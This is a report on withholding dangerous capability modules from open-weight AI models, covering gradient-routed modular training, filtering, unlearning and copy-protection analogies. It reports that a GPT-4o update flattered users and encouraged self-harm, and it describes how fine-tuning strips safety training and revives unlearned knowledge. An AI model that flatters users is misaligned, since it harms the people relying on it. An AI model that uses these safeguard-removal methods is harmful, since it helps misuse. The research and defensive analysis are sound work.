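# Withholding capability modules from open-weight AI models: how long the protection lasts

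## What it means to release a model without some of its parts

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Developers usually publish such a model whole, so anyone who downloads it to write essays or computer code also gets whatever it learned about viruses or breaking into networks. A developer can instead publish only part of the model, the core, and withhold a module, which is a set of parameters that the developer can add or remove without retraining the rest. The developer then offers the module only to users it has vetted. This arrangement works only if the people who have the core cannot, or will not, restore what is missing.

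### Weights and fine-tuning

The parameters, or weights, are numbers. A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with its weights through many multiplications and additions to produce a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, a program feeds the model large amounts of text, measures the error in each prediction, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. Whatever the model learns about virology is stored only in the values of its weights, and in an ordinary model it is spread across a great many of them.

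A finished model is a file that can fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the news site Forkast put the download at about 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per parameter.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once other people have copied them. NTIA, the US government agency that reviewed open weights in 2024, noted that a hosting site can take a model down, but people who already have it can keep sharing it. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to shut down. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users and encouraged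 self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Nor could a developer withdraw a published core model after learning that it holds more virology knowledge than tests showed.

Anyone who has the file can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Fine-tuning needs far less text and computing than training from nothing because the weights already encode grammar, reasoning and general science. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

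A model's size is a partial obstacle to running and fine-tuning it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines takes at least eight data-centre processors, about $200,000 of hardware, and that fine-tuning all its weights takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. Renting machines lowers the upfront cost, as does training only a small number of added weights.

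### Parts that a developer can leave out

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers that process the text in turn. Several of their components can be removed more or less cleanly.

In a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K3, experts are parallel blocks inside a layer, and a small trained component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. Deleting an expert is easy, but experts develop their specialties during training, and these need not match subjects such as virology. Deleting one may therefore make the model slightly worse at everything without removing much of its knowledge of virology.

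An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a core while the core stays fixed. The most common form is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. One core can work with many adapters, so a developer could publish the core and keep a virology adapter private. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) caution in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that LoRA adapters may be too small to absorb what a model learns in its main training.

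An output head is the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into an answer of a particular form, such as scores for the next token or a prediction about a protein. A model released without its head still computes those internal numbers. Since a head is usually small, training a replacement tends to take little compute.

An encoder translates an input, such as an image, a recording or a protein sequence, into numbers that the core can process. A model without its image encoder cannot read a photograph of a laboratory result, but it still has everything it learned from text about such results.

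Unlike these parts, the module that Roland and colleagues built was designed to hold one dangerous subject and nothing else. They added a small block for each subject to every layer and steered virology texts into the virology block during training. Anthropic collaborated on the research. Its article *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the work and adds that none of the company's production models uses the method.

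### Stages, users and contents

Proposals for "tiered" or "staged" release can mean very different things. Some spread a model's publication over time. The best-known case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI at first declined to publish in full because it feared misuse. In 2019 OpenAI released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile, outside partners studied the model. One group, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that fine-tuning could make it produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

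By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. When it published the largest version, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that motivated actors could build such models without any release. Staging the release allowed about nine months of study. Each early version was weaker at everything, not just at particular skills, and the plan ended with the release of the whole model. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3 in 2026, and Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes another, from monitored use to downloadable weights.

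Other schemes vary access by user. OpenAI says its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives security professionals it has vetted fewer refusals when they use its models for defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the policy as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Toh and Jain want public bodies to run a similar system, ranging from anonymous use of modest models to recorded use by vetted organisations. These schemes depend on hosted access, meaning that the model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor its use and cut people off. Toh and Jain observe that once somebody downloads the weights, the developer can no longer monitor, limit, update or withdraw that copy.

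Content tiers divide the model itself, so one person might have only the core while another has the core and the virology module. Roland and colleagues call each combination of parts a capability profile. One training run with four optional modules yields 16 profiles. A developer would still need to vet people for the module, so content tiers and user tiers go together in practice. But once the weights are public, only dividing the content can keep a skill out of public hands, which is presumably why Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights listed modular training among the methods that may make them safer.

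### Withheld, suppressed and locked capabilities

A developer that has trained a model with a virology module can delete the module and publish the core, which is everything else. Data filtering, which removes documents on a dangerous subject before training, could have produced much the same result. Either way, the capability is withheld because the published weights don't contain it. A user who wants it has to rebuild it by collecting texts on virology, judging which are sound and useful, and training the published model on them.

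Alternatively, the developer can leave the module in and train the model to refuse questions about viruses. This only suppresses the capability, and uncovering it is much easier than restoring a missing module. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over the model's existing capabilities, and that a little more fine-tuning revives the hidden skill. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review for governments, reported that fewer than 100 examples can reverse even techniques meant to resist such tampering.

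Most "unlearning" (attempts to erase knowledge from a finished model) also belongs here. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Ten examples on another subject cannot have taught the model virology, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

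The developer might also ship the module in encrypted or disabled form, so that it runs only with a key or on an approved chip. A user who finds the key or gets around the chip restriction unlocks the developer's own module at full strength, whereas a rebuilt module may be worse than the original. Casper and colleagues discuss tying models to secure hardware and expect it to help at best in niche applications.

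Withheld and suppressed capabilities look alike to a user, since neither model will help with virology, but fine-tuning can distinguish them. Roland and colleagues trained each of their models on a small sample of the missing subject, about half a million tokens, and measured how much of the capability returned. Models that had gone through unlearning recovered far more readily than models with the module deleted. A developer's claim to have removed a capability is therefore weak evidence without such a test. Some virology may have leaked into the core during training, in which case part of the capability is withheld and part is only suppressed.

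### Measuring how long protection survives

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Whether a protection survives is therefore a matter of degree, and four quantities are relevant.

Recovery cost is the computing, data and skill needed to bring a withheld capability back to the level of an unrestricted model. Researchers often report something narrower, such as the number of fine-tuning steps or tokens that a model withstands, and these figures can make the protection seem stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also consider it unsettled whether the difficulty of obtaining training data is a real barrier. For virology, I wouldn't expect the price of computing alone to show how hard recovery is in general, because choosing the right texts also takes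 expertise.

The time until the first recovery runs from the day the model is published to the day somebody has a working replacement for the missing part. It depends on who wants the capability as well as on the cost of restoring it. A capability that would take $500 to restore may stay missing for years if nobody wants it, and an expensive one may return within weeks if a rich organisation wants it. Outsiders may not learn of the first recovery, because a criminal group or an intelligence service has no reason to announce its success. The first known recovery therefore shows only that the protection had failed by that date, and it may have failed earlier.

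If the core scores C on a test, the full model F and the restored model R, the share of lost performance regained is (R − C) / (F − C). With hypothetical scores of 30, 70 and 60 per cent, the user has regained three quarters of the lost performance. The result depends heavily on the test. A restored model might answer exam questions on virology nearly as well as the original but still give poor advice on an experiment that has gone wrong.

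The last quantity is the number of people who can use the result. Tse and colleagues stress that ordinary users need not modify anything, because one skilled team can publish an altered model for everyone to download. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 whose makers had stripped out the safety training. It also counted 8,164 compressed copies, many of them small enough for home computers. Of 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models, it classed 25% as explicitly malicious. These makers had the easy task of uncovering suppressed capabilities. A virology module could be shared the same way, but only after someone had rebuilt it.

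### The determined users

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many people who download a model will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove its safeguards. How long the protection lasts depends on the others, whose means differ widely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) grades them by money, from under $1,000 to more than $10 million; by time, from less than a day to more than six months; and by technical skill, organisation, equipment and prior knowledge of the subject.

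Hobbyists are numerous and mostly casual. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers of stripped models, 61% of whom had published just one. Hobbyists have small budgets but share what they make. Companies can pay for engineers and may have a lawful purpose. A vaccine maker, for example, might want a virology model on its own machines to keep its research confidential. Companies also take part in the trade in altered models. The AI service Venice.ai commissioned a model with its refusals largely removed, and other people then put 73 repackaged versions on Hugging Face.

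Criminals need something that works and have little reason to build it if they can download it. Their resources vary widely. Zhang uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, in which the second level is a single person with good security skills, a few weeks and up to $10,000, and the third includes organised cybercrime groups. States are at the top. A capable state can hire virologists and train its own models, so a missing module may do little more than delay it.

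Prior knowledge varies within these groups. According to Zhang, an expert virologist needs only marginal help from a model, while a novice may depend on it for tasks that an expert finds routine. The novice would therefore gain the most from the missing module but would struggle to choose the texts for rebuilding it, and has to wait for someone more capable to rebuild it and share the result.

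## Training a model so that a capability can be cut out

The most direct way to produce a model without virology knowledge is to filter its training data. The developer runs a classifier, a small program that sorts texts by subject, to find the documents to discard. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that developers of leading models increasingly do this, but that inexpensive classifiers miss some hazardous documents and flag some harmless ones. They report that O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and it discarded more than 8% of the training data.

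Filtering also produces only one model per training run. A developer would have to train twice to publish a model without virology knowledge and offer vetted laboratories a version with it. Roland and colleagues consider this prohibitively expensive for the largest models. In July 2026 they published a method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), that produces both versions in one run. It collects virology knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can delete.

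### Steering a subject into its own neurons

Each layer of a transformer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that then processes each token. Earlier research suggests that models store much of their factual knowledge in the MLPs. GRAM leaves attention unchanged and adds small MLPs, called modules, beside the main one. Each module is for one dual-use subject, meaning one with both beneficial and harmful uses. In an experiment with an 800-million-parameter model, the main MLP in each layer had 6,400 neurons and each of the four modules had 640.

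The layer adds up the outputs of whichever MLPs are on:

y = m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + mₙEₙ(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that enters the block and y is the list that leaves it. E₁ is the core MLP, and E₂ to Eₙ are the modules. Each m is a switch set to 0 or 1, and m₁ is always 1. If virology is the only module switched on, y is the core's output plus the virology module's output. The label on each text sets the switches during training, and the developer sets them afterwards. GRAM has no trained router, unlike a mixture-of-experts model.

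When the model trains on a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module predict the next tokens together. The training program then always updates the module's weights, but it updates the core's weights only with a probability the developer chooses. Roland and colleagues set this probability to 0.3 for children's stories and 0.5 for scientific text. At 0.5, the core learns from about half of the virology batches, so Anthropic's short account of the method simplifies when it says that only the module learns from dual-use text. A higher probability makes the core better in general but leaves more virology in it after the module is deleted.

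Every batch of general text trains the core. On a fraction of these batches (20% in the experiments on scientific text), the program also switches on one randomly chosen module and trains it too, so that the module doesn't disrupt general performance when a vetted user has it on. On the rest, the core runs alone so that it learns to work without the modules.

An earlier method shows why this preparation is needed. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) steered the learning of 20 virology terms into one region of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting that region raised the model's loss, the standard measure of prediction error, by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text, probably because the rest of the model had come to rely on it. Restoring the model's performance took another 32 training steps on general text.

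To release a GRAM model, the developer deletes the modules' weights from every layer and publishes what is left. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the remaining core has the same shape as an ordinary model of that size, so standard software should run it. The developer keeps the four modules, which have about 49 million parameters each. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting dual-use modules before an open-weight release, although they present GRAM mainly as a way to control access to models that a developer hosts.

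Each of the four modules can be on or off independently, which gives 16 configurations. Filtering would need a separate training run for each. Training normally switched on at most one module at a time, so the 11 configurations with two or more on might not have worked. But the model predicted virology text as well with all four modules on as with the virology module alone. The reported tests cover six configurations: the core alone, the core with each single module, and the core with all four.

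### The compute ratio

Loss is awkward to compare across subjects and model sizes. It falls quickly at the start of training and slowly later, so a gap of 0.1 may stand for a little extra training or a great deal. Roland and colleagues therefore convert loss into training time. They first train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way. They then fit a curve to those measurements:

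L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

L is the loss after s training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants fitted separately for each subject. Inverting the curve gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss. The compute ratio is the number of steps the baseline needed to reach the tested model's loss, divided by the number it needed to reach its own final loss.

Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps, and its loss on virology text is 2.9 after 10,000 steps and 2.7 at the end. If a model without its virology module has a loss of 2.9, its compute ratio is 10,000 / 20,000 = 0.5, because it predicts virology text as well as the baseline did halfway through training. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the finished baseline, and a ratio above 1 means it does better. The developer wants a ratio near 1 for subjects it keeps and as low a ratio as possible for subjects it removes.

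In this made-up example, a ratio of 0.5 means that the loss is only about 7% higher than the baseline's, not that half the knowledge is gone. Removal can't bring the ratio close to zero in practice, because a model trained without virology papers can still predict much of the text in one from what it learned about English and science in general. It is therefore more useful to compare the result with a filtered model, which shows how well a model predicts the subject without having trained on it.

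### What deletion removed

The first experiment used two million short children's stories that a language model had written, each with one of 48 topic labels. Roland and colleagues gave four topics their own modules in a 26-million-parameter model and treated the other 44 as general text. They compared GRAM with filtering, with adapters trained on a filtered core, and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model towards near-random predictions on the topics it should lose. The compute ratios were:

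| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Adapters on a filtered core | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

GRAM came within 0.02 of filtering on every measure. The effect is visible in how GRAM continued a story that opens with a boy called Samuel waking before dawn to a whirring sound outside. With the alien module on, Samuel found a small, glowing alien in the yard. When the module was deleted, GRAM still wrote a coherent story, but Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields instead.

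These results depend on the settings. When the core never learned from the four special topics, its ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. When it learned from every batch on those topics, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.89. A developer can therefore remove topics more cleanly by accepting a somewhat weaker core. In another test, the program switched on a random module for every general batch, and the core's ratio without modules fell to 0.79. Increasing the number of modules from four to 20 did less harm, as the core stayed at about 0.88 and removed topics scored no higher than about 0.74.

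The second experiment used real dual-use text and an 800-million-parameter model. The general data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Four specialist subjects added about 40 million tokens each: virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity, and Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for specialised code. Because each subject made up only 0.25% of the data, GRAM was trained on it three or four times as often as that share would imply. The general data included papers from the same archive and in the same format as many of the specialist papers, so that the scores would reflect knowledge of the subject rather than familiarity with the format.

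GRAM again roughly matched filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on the subjects it removed, while using a fifth of the training compute for five configurations. With its module on, the model reached about 0.98 on virology, so a vetted user would lose very little. Loss was also measured word by word on selected example sentences. In one about the herpes virus, deleting the virology module raised the loss mainly on technical terms such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly changed it on grammatical words.

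However, the virology data in this experiment consisted of research papers. The core was still trained on educational web pages, some of which presumably explain what viruses are and how they spread, so deleting the module removes specialist knowledge but leaves introductory knowledge.

The third experiment repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to five billion parameters, with more data for larger models. The compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew, under both GRAM and filtering. The paper's tentative explanation is that a small model gets better at predicting virology papers mostly by learning English, which it can also learn from general text. A larger model has already learned English, so more of its improvement has to come from learning virology itself.

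This trend is encouraging, but it is relative to a baseline that also improves with size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The absolute level is what matters for misuse, because someone who downloads the core cares what it can do, not how far it trails an unreleased version. The evidence is also thinner for the largest models, since the team trained only one model per method at two billion and at five billion parameters. At five billion, they also changed how the program combined updates from different batches but did not adjust the other settings, and they regard GRAM's unusually high score on retained virology at that size as an anomaly.

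### Documents without labels

All of these results assume that the developer knows which documents are about virology, which is usually not the case for text from the web. Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels on a 400-million-parameter model by hiding half of the labels. Filtering and adapters treated unlabelled documents as general text, so the core learned from the virology among them. Both methods ended with a compute ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects. GRAM removed the subjects much more thoroughly, with a ratio of 0.60, but its general performance was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99 for filtering).

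GRAM handles an unlabelled batch by switching on every module and letting the whole model learn. Virology from such a batch can still collect mainly in the virology module, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues had already seen, which they call absorption. The labelled papers first make the virology module good at virology. On an unlabelled virology paper, the module then already supplies much of the right prediction, so little error is left for the core to learn from. In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues steered only the word "California" into a single position in a model's internal numbers, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" gathered there too.

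Shilov and colleagues measured how much a model still learns about the unwanted subject outside the neurons reserved for it. Their method, selective gradient masking, also reserves some neurons for that subject, but it prevents labelled text on the subject from changing the rest of the model. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the part to remove, and left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. From this unlabelled text, the rest of the model learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the amount. This percentage fell as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

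The half-labelled test hid labels at random, but a real classifier misses particular kinds of document, such as a forum thread that describes a laboratory technique in everyday language. These may look too different from the labelled papers for the module to absorb them. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors among their open questions. They also had to shrink the modules to about an eighth of their usual relative size for GRAM to perform well in this test, so the 0.60 comes from a different design than the 800-million-parameter results.

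Shilov and colleagues tested more realistic labeling errors by training a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia with the site's own automatic topic labels. At the same general performance, their method removed more biology knowledge than either a filter that discarded biology articles or a stricter one that also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach that performance. Together, these experiments are reasonable evidence that modular training handles imperfect labels better than filtering does, though all of them used models far too small to be useful to anyone planning an attack.

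### Adapters and older designs

If the data is well labeled, a developer can use a simpler method than GRAM. They can filter out the dual-use documents, train a core on the rest, and add a LoRA adapter for each dual-use subject. This core is never trained on documents labeled as virology, whereas GRAM's core is trained on many of them by design.

In the 800-million-parameter experiment, adapters and GRAM performed about equally well. In a single run at 200 million parameters, with GRAM's improved way of combining updates, adapters removed somewhat more of the capability (0.61 against 0.69 for GRAM) but left a weaker core (0.94 against 0.99). Roland and colleagues point out that the small amount of specialist text favoured adapters, which have limited capacity. When they swapped the parts, putting adapters into GRAM and small MLPs onto a filtered core, the results barely changed. How the developer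 trains the removable part evidently matters more than the part's architecture.

Adapters combine less well. Virology performance dropped when the developer switched on all four together, so a laboratory that needed both virology and nuclear physics might need an adapter trained for the combination. But this affects only the hosted versions. If a developer wants to publish one core and has accurate labels, adapters look at least as good as GRAM and are easier to build, so missing labels are the main reason to use GRAM.

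The idea of removable parts predates both methods. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced the MLP in every layer with eight full-sized experts, one for each source of text, such as court opinions, medical papers or product reviews. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On average, perplexity was 18.2 with the matching expert and 28.5 without it, compared with 30.6 for a model that had never trained on that source. Removing the expert therefore undid most of the benefit of training on the source. Gururangan and colleagues warned that removal doesn't guarantee that the model retains nothing from the source, because all sources also train the shared attention blocks.

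DEMix has no shared core MLP, so every expert must learn the language from its own training data. That works for a source with billions of words, but a rare subject has too little text. On the children's stories, DEMix reached a compute ratio of only 0.25 on general text and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep. GRAM's small modules avoid this problem because they only have to add virology to a core that has already learned the language.

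Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built *FlexOlmo* for a different purpose, to let organisations contribute to a shared model without handing over their data and withdraw later if they wish. Each data owner takes a public model with seven billion parameters, freezes it, and trains an extra expert on its own text. The combined model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters. Since the public part never changes, removing an expert removes everything the model learned from that owner's data.

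Unlike the GRAM experiments, FlexOlmo also reports scores on actual tasks. The public model scored 8.2 on mathematics and 1.1 on programming, while the model with all its experts scored 48.5 and 17.2. A developer that published only the public part of such a model would withhold most of its ability in both subjects. Shi and colleagues did not test virology or any other dangerous subject, and the scores don't show how the public model would respond to further training.

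### Entangled capabilities

In the same experiment, Shi and colleagues removed news articles from the public model's training data and used them to train a news expert. The public model still scored 76.0 at writing news, compared with 80.7 for the full model. The public model had learned nearly everything it needed for this from general web text, so withholding the news expert would remove very little of the capability.

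Cloud and colleagues call capabilities entangled when a model performs different tasks with computations that overlap or depend on one another. Their example is that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon. If a developer removes only texts about weapons, the model may still be able to work out the missing information from ordinary biology. Removing enough biology to prevent that may make the model useless to biologists. Modular training may allow a better compromise between preventing misuse and keeping the model useful, but Cloud and colleagues don't claim that it removes the need for one.

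*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) shows how this happens with much smaller pieces of knowledge. The paper describes a one-billion-parameter model trained on about six million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, all articles shared one group of neurons, and each article also had its own combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. When one article's combination was replaced with that of the most similar article, the model lost most facts that appeared only in the first article and kept facts that appeared in several.

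Some of the facts that appeared in only one article also survived the deletion. Ghosal and colleagues retrained a model without those articles, and it could predict the same facts, presumably from related material. In such a case the deletion has worked as well as deleting an article can. To remove the facts, the developer would have to remove the related material as well.

That makes the model less useful to legitimate users. When Shilov and colleagues filtered only biology articles out of Wikipedia, the model also became worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The stricter filter, which removed those subjects too, made its predictions on them even worse. A developer that defines its virology module broadly will publish a core that is less helpful to doctors. Virologists would need to judge how much dangerous ability remains with a narrower definition, and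 none of these experiments included such an assessment.

### Limits of the evidence

Nearly everything known about GRAM comes from measurements of loss. Roland and colleagues note that loss strongly predicts performance on practical tasks, but it averages over every word in a text. A core could be poor at predicting virology papers and still get right the few details that matter for a dangerous procedure. Conversely, a core with only slightly higher loss may be completely unable to plan an experiment. Shilov and colleagues explain that their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous capabilities. The largest GRAM model may also be too small for the harder tests.

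Scale is also a problem, because Kimi K3 is 560 times the size of the largest model in the GRAM experiments. Kimi K3 also uses a trained router, which the GRAM models lacked, and nobody has shown how GRAM's modules would behave alongside one. Roland and colleagues add that building GRAM into a commercial training system would take significant effort and that developers may prefer to avoid the complexity.

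Roland and colleagues also stopped before instruction tuning. A newly trained model only continues text, and developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of requests and good answers. They don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. If the developer tuned the core with the virology module attached, some virology could move into the core through the example answers. If it tuned the core alone, the module might no longer work with the changed core when a vetted user switched it on.

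Finally, a low compute ratio applies only to the core as published. Users can paste virology papers into the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is. Users can also train the core further. GRAM held up about as well as filtering in the half-million-token fine-tuning test, but Roland and colleagues designed that test to represent an adversary with limited means. They expect anyone with substantially more data or computing power to partly recover the capability.

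## Copy protection for films, music and games

Roland and colleagues published GRAM in July 2026, so nobody yet knows how long a deleted module stays missing once many people have the core. Copy protection has a record of about 30 years, which shows what sellers could do after a lock failed and includes some of the few measurements of what a delay is worth. Copy protection mostly resembles a locked capability rather than a deleted one, because the customer receives the whole film or game in a form that only approved equipment is supposed to open.

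### The key in the customer's hands

Encryption normally protects a message from outsiders, who can't read it without the key that the sender and receiver share. A film company that sells encrypted discs has a harder problem, because it wants to stop the receiver, its own customer, from copying the film. The customer's player has to decrypt the film to show it, so the customer owns a device that contains the key.

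Manufacturers can make the decryption key hard to find by sealing it in a chip or scattering it through a program. But while the film is playing, the key and the decrypted picture must be somewhere in the machine, and an owner with patience and the right tools can look for them. This is easiest on a personal computer, where the owner controls all the other software. After an early attack on high-definition discs, the security expert Bruce Schneier told TechNewsWorld that trying to make digital content impossible to copy was futile.

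The manufacturers also have to protect the key in every model of player, because an attacker needs only one model that protects it badly. Once somebody has decrypted a film, other people can copy the decrypted version without breaking the protection themselves.

Around 1996 the film and electronics industries introduced the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypted films on DVD with a cipher that its designers kept secret. Its 40-bit keys allowed about a trillion possibilities, few enough for a computer to search. In 1999 a group that included the programmer Jon Lech Johansen broke the system, and a program called DeCSS let anyone with a computer decrypt a DVD. The industry had no practical way to repair CSS, because a new cipher would not have worked in the players people already owned or protected the discs already sold.

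### Keys that the industry could revoke

The designers of the next system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), tried to fix both weaknesses. AACS protects Blu-ray discs and also protected HD DVD. It uses 128-bit keys and AES, a published cipher that outside experts had studied for years. It also lets the industry revoke the keys of a compromised player.

Each licensed player holds a set of device keys, and each disc carries a block of data. A player combines the two to calculate the key that opens the film. If a player's device keys leak, the licensing body, AACS LA, changes the block on future discs so that those device keys no longer produce the film's key. The owner of the affected player has to install an update with new keys to watch new films. Discs already on sale don't change, so the leaked keys still open them.

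The first discs protected by AACS went on sale in April 2006. That December, a programmer using the name Muslix64 found the keys to individual films in the memory of a software player, without breaking AES. Digital Trends reported that the licensing body blamed "specific implementations" rather than AACS itself, although reviewers noted that the specification did not seem to cover this kind of attack. By mid-February 2007, others had found a key that could decrypt every disc released up to then.

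AACS LA could have revoked the compromised players' keys, but this would also have stopped law-abiding customers from playing discs, as *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), from Princeton University's centre for information technology policy, pointed out. Instead, the software companies first issued new versions, and AACS LA told customers to refresh their keys through an online update. Its spokesman, Michael Ayers, said the organisation could respond to future attacks in the same way, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *DVD Security Group Says It Fixed Flaws* (2007). The digital rights group EFF quoted a journalist who called revocation "a blunt instrument" because it affected everyone who used the software, whether or not they had copied a film.

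Revocation was also slow. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) explains that the licence gave manufacturers 90 days' notice before AACS LA could revoke their keys. The first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due to go on sale on 22 May 2007. On 17 May SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, released an update that could already copy them. SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until AACS LA had revoked the others. AACS LA could revoke that key too, but only after another 90 days, and SlySoft could meanwhile collect more keys and use them one at a time.

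Later versions of the protection lasted for varying lengths of time. SlySoft's software could copy discs with an updated block five days after their release in April 2008, and on the day of release that August. Nobody published the keys for the versions released in September and October 2008 until about six months later. AACS LA was able to keep issuing new versions until at least 2022 because film studios kept selling new discs that customers wanted. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can change the protection only on its next model, just as a studio can change it only on discs it has not yet sold.

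Revocation is more precise for standalone players. Ayers told reporters, in remarks that CDRinfo republished, that each such player has its own keys, so AACS LA can disable one without affecting the rest. This helps if a key leaks once, but less if the attacker has found a weakness in that model of player, because the same method should work on another unit.

### HDCP and the secret behind every key

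Revocation assumes that an attacker who learns some keys cannot work out others. The design of High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) did not ensure this. Intel developed HDCP to encrypt video on the cable between a device such as a disc player and a screen. Its first specification is dated February 2000. Before the player sends a picture, it checks that the screen is licensed, and the two agree on a key for that session.

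Every device has a list of 40 secret numbers and a public rule for selecting 20 numbers from such a list. Two devices exchange rules, and each applies the other's rule to its own list and adds up the selected numbers. Both get the same total, which becomes their shared key. Someone who sees only the two rules can't calculate it.

Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (2006) illustrates this with four secret numbers per device instead of 40:

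| Device | Secret numbers | Public rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 26, 19, 12, 7 | Add the 1st and 2nd |
| Bob | 13, 13, 22, 5 | Add the 2nd and 4th |
| Charlie | 22, 16, 5, 19 | Add the 1st and 3rd |
| Diane | 10, 21, 11, 14 | Add the 2nd and 3rd |

Alice applies Bob's rule to her own numbers and gets 19 + 7 = 26. Bob applies Alice's rule to his and gets 13 + 13 = 26. The totals match because the licensing authority calculated every device's secret numbers from a single master table. If S is that table and v is a device's public rule, written as a row of ones and zeros, its secret numbers are

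u = Sv

and, with a symmetric S, the key that Alice and Bob share is the same whichever of them calculates it:

u(Alice) · v(Bob) = u(Bob) · v(Alice)

The difficulty is that these equations are linear, meaning that they contain only sums and multiples of the unknown numbers. Suppose a fifth device, Ed, has the rule "add the 1st and 4th", and his secret numbers are x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. Alice knows that a handshake with Ed would give 26 + 7 = 33 on her side. On his side it would give x₁ + x₂, so x₁ + x₂ = 33. Bob, Charlie and Diane can each write a similar equation:

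x₂ + x₄ = 18
x₁ + x₃ = 41
x₂ + x₃ = 24

School algebra then gives Ed's secret numbers as 25, 8, 16 and 10. The four devices never communicated with Ed and needed only his public rule.

In 2001, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that the same reasoning works on the real system. Each device whose keys an attacker knows supplies more equations about the master table. With 40 devices whose rules differ sufficiently, a desktop computer can solve for every part of the table that matters in a few seconds. In simulations, a random set of 40 devices was enough 29.5% of the time, and a set of 50 was enough 99.9% of the time. An attacker could extract the keys from devices or buy them, as the authority sold them to licensed manufacturers at $16,000 for 10,000 sets.

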